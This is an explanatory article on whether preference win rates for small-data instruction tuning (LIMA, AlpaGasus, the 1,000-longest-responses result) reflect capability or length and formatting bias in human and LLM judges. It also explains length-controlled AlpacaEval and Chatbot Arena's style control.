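# Length and Style Confounds in LIMA-Type Results: Do Preference Wins Measure Capability?

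## What a preference win measures and how judges respond to length

A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction fine-tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and responses so that it answers requests. Many requests, such as those for a travel plan or a cover letter, have no single right answer, so developers often compare assistants by preference. A person or another language model reads two answers and picks the better one.

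An answer can win a preference comparison by being more accurate, but also by being longer, tidier or more pleasant to read. The difference matters for work since 2023 reporting that a small, well-chosen dataset is enough to make a good assistant, because the evidence is mostly preference wins. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues challenged that work by showing that training on the 1,000 longest responses in an ordinary dataset usually does better than training on the carefully chosen sets.

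### LIMA and AlpaGasus

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMA 65B model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and picked the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

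The curated examples in LIMA were long, with an average response of nearly 700 tokens (word fragments). For the Stack Exchange examples, Zhou and colleagues kept top answers with a score of at least 10 and removed any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The wikiHow articles had no minimum length but averaged 1,811 tokens.

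Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants, and could say that neither answer was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so Bard won outright 42% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found largely the same trends, with GPT-4 preferring LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

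Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a thousand good examples should be plenty, and the researchers took LIMA's results as strong support for the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, LIMA and Alpaca 65B have almost the same abilities because they share their pretraining, so crowd workers must have preferred LIMA mostly for its presentation. LIMA's win can't establish the hypothesis, though, because a model that had learned more from its fine-tuning data might win in the same way.

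Zhou and colleagues' test of data quality may also be confounded by length. They fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. But the filters included the 1,200-character minimum, so the two training sets could differ in length as well as quality, and ChatGPT's grades may themselves have depended on length.

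In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human curators with a language model. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to score the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,002 instructions with responses by an older OpenAI model. Each response was scored for accuracy from 0 to 5, and they kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA models fine-tuned on this subset beat the same models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca across four test sets. They also beat models fine-tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so selecting examples by score contributed to the gain.

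It is harder to say what kind of work. On tests with checkable answers, the larger AlpaGasus model and its Alpaca counterpart scored close together. AlpaGasus led by less than a point on three tests and trailed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored 46.1 and Alpaca scored 47.9. Language models also selected the training data as well as judging the outcome. If GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the selecting, gave fuller responses higher marks, the dataset would have favored them before anyone compared two answers.

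### How a pairwise comparison works

Two models answer the same instructions. For each instruction, a judge sees the instruction and both answers, without the models' names, and picks one answer or declares a tie. Some experimenters ask for scores instead. Chen and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings.

If the judge is a language model (an LLM judge), the experimenter then runs every pair again with the answers in the opposite order. Early LLM judges' verdicts often depended on the order. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested judges on pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. To correct for this, they counted a win only when an answer won in both orders, and called inconsistent results a tie. Chen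 and colleagues were a little more lenient. They counted a win plus a draw as a win, and a win plus a loss as a tie.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. Chen and colleagues also ran a small human study of the larger AlpaGasus model against Alpaca, in which three people voted on 160 prompts. AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Its win rate is 39% if ties count as losses, 59% if they count as half a win, and 66% if they are left out. The "equal or better" measure in the LIMA study counts ties as wins, which would give 79%.

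Showing judges each pair of answers in both orders controls for position bias but not for length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either order.

### Why a longer answer might win

Suppose longer answers win more often. Several quite different things could be going on.

The longer answer may contain more that the reader can use, in which case the judge is right to prefer it. For example, a recipe that gives quantities and an oven temperature is more useful than one that doesn't.

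Or the judge may reward length itself, so that adding a paragraph on the history of the omelette would make the same recipe more likely to win. This preference for the longer answer beyond what its content warrants is length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias.

Or a third factor, such as worked reasoning, may both improve the answer and lengthen it. A model that writes out the steps of a calculation is more likely to get the right total, and the steps make the answer longer. A judge who picks that answer may be rewarding the correct total, and might have liked the total alone just as much.

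A correlation between length and win rate is consistent with all of these explanations. Telling them apart requires changing an answer's length while holding its content fixed, or the reverse, and checking whether the judge's preference changes.

### GPT-4 as a judge

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers that add no information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that covered everything twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%, or 2 of the 23.

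That result favors GPT-4, but repetition is about the crudest form of padding. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested a wider range. They proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy. Repeating text makes an answer longer without adding to its information mass.

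Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard test set, in different ways and compare each version with its own ordinary answers. The judge had to pick one answer every time, so 50% meant parity. Answers pasted three times over scored below 50%, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail scored far below it. But telling GPT-4 to be detailed raised its win rate to 65.8%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 16.0%. They conclude that longer answers do better mainly because they contain more information.

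This is probably right, and it is evidence against the idea that the judge just measures length, but it doesn't show that the extra information was worth having. Entropy measures how much information a text contains, and a reader may have wanted less. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of well over 500 words, while people preferred the much shorter one.

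In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how judges weigh length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the factual errors, language errors and length (about 100 or about 50 words), and corrected by hand any answers that did not follow the instructions. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each version starts at about 1000 points and gains or loses points with every comparison. A version rated R_A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against one rated R_B, where a tie counts as half a win.

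| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated the long answer with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65%. It did draw the line at major errors. The crowd workers did not: they put even the long answer with major errors ahead of the short correct one. Only the experts placed the short correct answer above both, and over the minor errors they were nearly indifferent. (They judged just 200 pairs, so their ratings are rough.)

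The LLM judges in this experiment were partly following instructions, because their prompt listed level of detail among the things to assess. A 50-word answer also presumably contains less information than a 100-word one, so the experiment cannot separate length bias from a preference for information. It does show that a preference for length or information can outweigh a few factual errors.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school maths problems. The maths-trained model was much better at maths. But when GPT-4o judged answers to maths questions using LIMA's comparison prompt, the LIMA-trained model had the higher win rate, even though it got a significant number of answers wrong.

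### People like longer answers too

Human judges also seem to be influenced by length, which matters because LIMA's headline figures come from human judgments. In Hu and colleagues' study, human judges gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%, penalizing brevity more than GPT-4 did.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, measures the preference for length more directly. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, LLM judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that its 13 crowd workers preferred longer outputs, and that the LLM judges used in their place preferred longer outputs and lists. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyses the judgments that Zheng and colleagues released and finds a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both GPT-4 and the human annotators.

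Not every dataset shows a preference for longer responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found none in the human and AI feedback it collected, and attributed the difference to experimental set-up. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the preference in human data is consistent but modest, and too weak for length alone to predict which answer people chose. Some of this preference may not be bias, since longer answers are sometimes better.

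In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences with human ones on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between pairs of assistant conversations. People tended to choose the longer conversation. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they did, and often disagreed when they chose the shorter one. By Saito and colleagues' standard, an unbiased judge would match the human choice equally often in both situations. On their measure of departure from that standard, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. So in this dataset, GPT-4 favored longer conversations more strongly than people did.

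The usual defence of LLM judges is that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. If both people and LLM judges favour longer answers, part of that agreement may come from a shared bias.

### Judges in 2026

GPT-4 and other models of its time judged LIMA and AlpaGasus, so the evidence above applies to those results. A preference win reported today probably comes from a much newer judge, and the 2026 audits conflict on how newer judges treat length.

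In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. All 21 correlations were negligible, below 0.011. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one grading prompt and one measure, and they do not claim that length bias has disappeared.

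*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested some of the same models as judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the fair verdict was a tie. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated and missing content, all five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

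In Norman and colleagues' audit, the Llama model and both Gemini models had correlations of 0.0025 or less. The difference from Soumik's results most likely comes from the study design. MT-Bench answers come from different assistants and differ in many ways at once, which can hide a judge's preference for length, whereas Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length. Soumik used only fifty pairs, but they seem the better guide to length bias. If Soumik's results are right, a wordy model would look better with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge than with Claude Sonnet 4, and win rates from the two judges would not be comparable.

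The most recent models may have gone further in Claude's direction. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took 500 pairs of correct answers, each with one clearer answer, and padded either the clearer answer or the other one. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, penalized it. When the clearer answer was padded, each of the five changed its verdict more often than chance would produce, by over 5 cases in 100. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias too, although a careful human reader might also mark an answer down for padding. They told every judge to ignore length, an instruction that many evaluation prompts omit.

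Judges' bias toward other features of style has not faded in the same way. Soumik also gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as before, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and a near-neutral +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude strongly preferred markdown even though it disliked extra length. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for the four judges that strongly preferred it. The judges were therefore not simply choosing the version that was easier to read.

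*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) extends this kind of test to scientific ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, varies how the same idea is written up and measures the effect on the judge's scores, rankings, and selection of the best few ideas. The paper finds that writing style biases the evaluation, which ideally would depend only on the idea.

Tone also affects judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges reacted at least as strongly as the 2024 judges. Some of those reactions may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, but no one has yet had people judge the same rewrites.

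## Testing LIMA and AlpaGasus against the 1,000 longest responses

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's examples by hand, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs by running GPT-3.5 Turbo over all of Alpaca. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler rule. They selected Alpaca examples by length alone, keeping the 1,000 with the longest responses, and called the result Alpaca-1k-longest.

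They fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on this dataset, on LIMA, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest, and on all of Alpaca. So "LIMA" in this section means the 7B model trained on LIMA's data, not the 65B model that crowd workers judged, and "AlpaGasus" means the top 1,000 examples, not the original 9,229. They used the same training settings for the three small datasets.

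Each model answered 1,030 instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 then scored the answers in pairs, giving each answer 1 to 10, with each pair presented in both orders. The judging prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria.

With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the 1,000 longest responses beat LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest, a win rate of 59% if ties count as half a win. It beat AlpaGasus by 67.7% to 15.8% and full Alpaca by 72.4% to 15.2%. With PaLM-2 as judge, the result against LIMA was similar (47.0% to 26.1%), and the margins over AlpaGasus and full Alpaca were even wider than with GPT-4.

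GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of the winning Alpaca-1k-longest examples 3.5 out of 5, below the AlpaGasus cutoff of 4.5. These scores are strong evidence that it did not fill AlpaGasus with long responses. The 1,000 examples it scored highest averaged 64 tokens, compared with 51 for Alpaca as a whole and 257 for Alpaca-1k-longest.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more to learn from and are harder to memorize. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) offers weak support for the first idea. It used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that the length of a text in Alpaca correlated at 0.92 with the number of features it activated. But a longer text will activate more features almost whatever it contains. The results may only show that the model learned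 to write long, detailed answers and that the judges liked them.

A comparison with random selection fits either account. With PaLM-2 as the judge, the longest-response model beat one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples by 72.1% to 9.9%. In Evol-Instruct, a 70,000-example dataset whose responses average 265 tokens, the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. Picking the longest responses helps much less when the typical response is already long.

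### Where the result fails

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, and added two standard tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and reports the win rate as a percentage. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score a model's answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Test and pretrained model | Alpaca-1k-longest | LIMA | AlpaGasus | Full Alpaca |
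|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 2.74 | 2.69 | 2.74 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 7.13 | 6.76 | 4.91 | 3.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-13B | 4.80 | 5.64 | 4.87 | 3.90 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.80 | 6.18 | 6.06 | 5.35 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 5.32 | 5.18 | 4.70 | 5.40 |

The 1,000 longest responses score highest in only three of the six rows, and in one of those they lead by 0.01. They score below both LIMA and AlpaGasus with Llama-2-13B on AlpacaEval and with Mistral-7B on MT-Bench. LIMA also beats them in the direct comparison on Llama-2-13B, by 44.3% to 36.2% with GPT-4 as judge.

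Many of these gaps are tiny. The 0.42-point lead over LIMA in the first row corresponds to three or four of the 805 instructions. All of these models lose to GPT-4 Turbo more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room for their AlpacaEval scores to differ.

The direct wins over AlpaGasus are much larger and hold for all three pretrained models, but they don't always mean better results against other opponents. On Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 preferred the longest-response model to AlpaGasus by 65.9% to 17.4%. The two models did about equally well when each was compared with GPT-4 Turbo, although the longest-response model's answers were twice as long.

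### Does length explain the wins?

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks and call them "conclusive evidence" that length bias does not explain their results. The evidence is stronger for comparisons with some opponents than with others.

*Long Is More for Alignment* compares the length of its model's answers with LIMA's. On the 1,030 instructions, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest responses averaged 225 tokens per answer and LIMA averaged 212, even though LIMA's training responses were twice as long. That 13-token gap seems too small to explain the win over LIMA. On AlpacaEval, however, the same models averaged 1,810 and 1,360 characters, so the longest-response model did write more there.

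Answers of equal length can also differ in content. When asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary, the LIMA model listed the same restaurant several times for each day, and its answer broke off on day three. The longest-response model covered all five days, though it recommended a cheese that does not exist. In this example, at least, a judge who prefers the second answer is responding to a real difference in quality.

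The Mistral-7B results are better evidence, because a preference for longer answers can't easily explain them. On AlpacaEval, the version trained on the 1,000 longest responses gave shorter answers than the LIMA version (937 characters against 1,197) and still scored slightly higher. In the direct comparison, its answers were again shorter (184 tokens against 208), and it won by 44.2% to 33.9%. On Llama-2-13B, the two versions' AlpacaEval answers were almost equally long, and the LIMA version did better. So answer length does not predict the winner in the comparisons with LIMA.

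Length matters much more in the comparisons with AlpaGasus and full Alpaca, because on Llama-2-7B those models normally write less than half as much as the longest-response model. Zhao and colleagues tried to even out the lengths. With Llama-2-7B, they stopped the models from ending an answer before the 150th token. With Mistral-7B, they prompted the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models to write a set number of paragraphs and, for the AlpaGasus comparison only, prompted the longest-response model to use as few words as possible.

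The longest-response model still won every time, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for their view, but its lead shrank each time. The table gives the lead as wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Comparison | GPT-4, ordinary answers | GPT-4, similar lengths | PaLM-2, ordinary answers | PaLM-2, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, against AlpaGasus | 52 | 34 | 65 | 30 |
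| Llama-2-7B, against full Alpaca | 57 | 49 | 71 | 49 |
| Mistral-7B, against AlpaGasus | 53 | 13 | 60 | 19 |
| Mistral-7B, against full Alpaca | 69 | 33 | 73 | 18 |

With Mistral-7B, evening out the lengths removed more than half of every lead. Much of each lead therefore depended on length, or on the extra content that came with it.

Both methods of controlling for length can bias the results. A model made to write past its normal stopping point is likely to ramble, and judges mark rambling down, so the Llama-2-7B figures probably understate the role of length. AlpaGasus's responses also remained shorter in that test, at 153 tokens against 202. Asking the longest-response model for as few words as possible may have made it omit useful content, which would overstate the role of length. The Mistral comparison with full Alpaca avoids both problems because only the Alpaca model had a special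 prompt. The longest-response model's lead fell by half or more in that comparison. None of these tests included LIMA.

Zhao and colleagues also raised the maximum answer length on AlpacaEval from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer from their best Llama-2-7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, and the model's win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. This provides little evidence about ordinary answers, because raising the limit only affects answers that had reached it, and 2,048 tokens is several times the average length. Most of the added text probably came from a few answers in which the model failed to stop.

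Zhao and colleagues also followed one model through its training. After an early phase, its answers became shorter while its AlpacaEval win rate kept rising, so longer answers do not explain that rise. They suggest that the model was learning to produce "more refined structures", which may be right, but structure is partly a matter of style. They tracked only this one model, which they trained on a rewritten version of the dataset with random noise added to its inputs (NEFTune).

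Volunteers also compared answers to 100 instructions, casting 425 votes. They were told to judge helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and not to vote for an answer just because of its length. The longest-response model had a win rate of 71.0%, but its only opponent was full Alpaca, the weakest of the three in GPT-4's direct comparisons and the one with the shortest answers. People therefore shared the LLM judges' preference in the most lopsided case, but the study did not test whether they would prefer the longest-response model to LIMA.

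### Rewriting the responses

Zhao and colleagues then tried to improve the 1,000 long responses. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain the flaws in each one, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure, and then to write a better answer with the same content. In the prompt, they suggested adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words".

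The rewritten responses were slightly shorter on average, at 244 tokens instead of 257. Training Llama-2-7B on them instead of the originals still raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers shortened from 1,810 to 1,732 characters. Adding NEFTune raised the win rate to 7.88%.

The same pattern holds for Mistral-7B in direct comparisons with LIMA. Its answers averaged 184 tokens before the rewrite and 187 after, but its win rate rose from 44.2% to 59.8% and its loss rate fell from 33.9% to 19.2%. On Llama-2-13B, rewriting turned a loss to LIMA into a clear win. MT-Bench scores also rose, though Mistral-7B's 6.00 was still lower than the scores for LIMA and AlpaGasus.

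Zhao and colleagues reasonably take the AlpacaEval result as a sign that length isn't decisive. But it also shows that their length checks don't control for style. Two sets of answers can be equally long and still differ in layout, tone and arrangement of detail, so a judge that prefers bullet points could favor one set for that reason alone.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from style. The prompt asked about accuracy, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have corrected mistakes as it rewrote the responses, and training on better responses could have produced better answers. Finding out would require training a model on responses with new formatting but unchanged wording.

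Another problem with the direct comparisons is that the judging prompt listed the same four criteria as the rewriting prompt: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. In effect, GPT-3.5 Turbo revised the training data to meet the criteria used for judging.

### Whether the extra detail helps

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 as judge. The 1,000 longest Alpaca responses beat the full dataset by 45 points (again, wins minus losses) and beat 1,000 examples chosen by ChatGPT's scores by 41. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, the 1,000 longest beat the full dataset by 14. Shen did not test against LIMA.

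Shen started from the superficial alignment hypothesis. If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, the best examples show the style people like, which includes detail. Zhao and colleagues had attributed the same result to the information in long responses.

To see what GPT-4 was rewarding, Shen read 50 pairs of answers in which the longest-response model had beaten full Alpaca, along with GPT-4's explanations. In 33 pairs, both answers followed the instruction about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the winner for being more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In 4 pairs, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed.

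Shen treats the 4 bad verdicts as an error rate of 8% and concludes that GPT-4 is reliable enough. The other 33 cases are more informative. In these, two thirds of the wins, the longest-response model was no better at doing what was asked, and the reader preferred its answer because it said more. Extra detail helps a user who wants it, but it is poor evidence of greater ability. The sample is also small, and the reader knew GPT-4's verdict and reasons before forming an opinion.

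Zhao and colleagues give an example from Mistral-7B in which the more detailed answer is less accurate. The question gives four quarterly percentages, 90, 92, 81 and 88, whose average is 87.75. The model trained on the longest responses wrote out the sum, divided by four and got 88.5. The LIMA model answered 88%, which is correct to the nearest percent.

Shen also removed "level of details" from the judging prompt and told GPT-4 not to let length influence it. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time. That could mean length had little influence in the first place, or that the instruction had little effect.

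### Training settings can change the winner

The two studies disagree on one dataset, Evol-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues found that the 1,000 longest responses beat the full 70,000, by 44.8% to 31.5%. Shen, who calls the dataset WizardLM, found that the 1,000 longest lost to the full set. The longest responses won only after Shen raised their number to 4,200.

The most likely reason is a difference in training settings. Shen used the same settings for every dataset, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on the small datasets and 3 on the full one, with different learning rates. A dataset of 1,000 examples needs more epochs to have much effect, but changing the settings means that the models trained on the small and full datasets differ in more than their data.

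Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, tested how much training settings matter for LIMA and Alpaca-1k-longest. They took two common values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs, and trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset with all 16 combinations. They then had GPT-4o compare the answers on three test sets, with an instruction to ignore length.

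Five combinations favored Alpaca-1k-longest on all three test sets, and two favored LIMA. A researcher using the same pretrained model, test questions and judge could therefore report either dataset as better just by choosing the settings. Mistral-7B's results also varied with the settings.

Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the settings that produce the best models. In their tests these were two combinations with 15 epochs, the higher learning rate and the larger batch size. They write that Alpaca-1k-longest is "arguably" superior at these settings, in line with the original finding. The hedge is justified, because neither combination is among the seven with a consistent winner. Several of those seven produced poor models. The two that favored LIMA, for example, did clearly worse than the reference settings on both datasets.

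Many of the other studies that Moon and colleagues surveyed trained for only 3 epochs on datasets of this size, which generally produced worse models than training for 15. Zhao and colleagues trained for 15, so undertraining probably didn't cause their result. But the gap between the two datasets is small enough for ordinary training choices to reverse it.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 5,000 Evol-Instruct examples, choosing either those with the longest responses or a varied set without near-duplicates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on the longest responses had a higher raw win rate (5.86% vs. 4.91%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (7.04% vs. 9.55%), which estimates the result if a model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

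## Removing length and formatting from a win rate

The length-controlled win rate that reversed Yang and colleagues' ranking is a statistical estimate, made without editing any answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to the existing verdicts of AlpacaEval's judge and uses it to predict what they would have been had the answers been equally long. Later that year, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers from unnamed models, applied a similar method to human votes.

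### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so there are no ties to count. Dubois and colleagues model each probability as a sum of three terms, passed through the logistic function:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

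The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50%, and a negative sum gives less.

The model term is a single number for how strong the model is compared with the baseline. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(d/s), where d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra length barely changes the term. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, and for this difficulty affecting some models' results more than others'.

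To remove the influence of length, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, leave the other terms unchanged, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

In an invented example that omits the instruction term, a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The two terms add up to 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero leaves only the model term and lowers the chance to 40%.

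The length coefficient comes from comparing a model's results across instructions. It is positive if the model does better where its answers are longest relative to the baseline's. Each model has its own coefficient, so the same extra length can lower one model's adjusted win rate more than another's.

Adjusting for length with a regression works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If they are nearly always shorter, the regression has to extrapolate to answers that the model rarely writes. This is a concern for small models fine-tuned on datasets like Alpaca. Alpaca 7B's length-controlled win rate is 5.9%, more than double its raw 2.6%, but nobody knows whether the model could write useful longer answers.

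Dubois and colleagues tested the method by prompting models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives some of the win rates, in percent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
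| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the control and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. For Mixtral, the control removed almost all of the effect. But Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail, enough to match GPT-4's ordinary answers, though some of that gain may reflect better answers.

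On the public leaderboard, the length control mostly helped proprietary models, which often write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Snorkel's version of Mistral, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that this pattern would fit with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

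They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, but their test of the improvement gives p = 0.07, so it could be chance. Arena voters also favor longer answers, as the next section shows, so agreement with them does not prove that a score is free of length bias. If the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than the voters did.

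The method has a loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless. But nearly all the losses now came with very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length, and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

The fix penalizes large length coefficients, so the regression attributes bad results to the model first. This brought the score down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A simpler control averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter. It did far worse, as the same trick raised that score by 40.8 points.

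### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena computes its scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that estimates each chatbot's strength from pairwise votes. If chatbots A and B have strengths β_A and β_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is logistic(β_A − β_B). The regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to this regression. They are the differences in length, in markdown headers, in bold elements and in lists:

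probability that A wins = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts and then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalization, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each γ is a style coefficient shared by all the models. The model strengths estimated by this regression are the style-controlled scores.

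LMSYS also ran the regression with length alone and with formatting alone.
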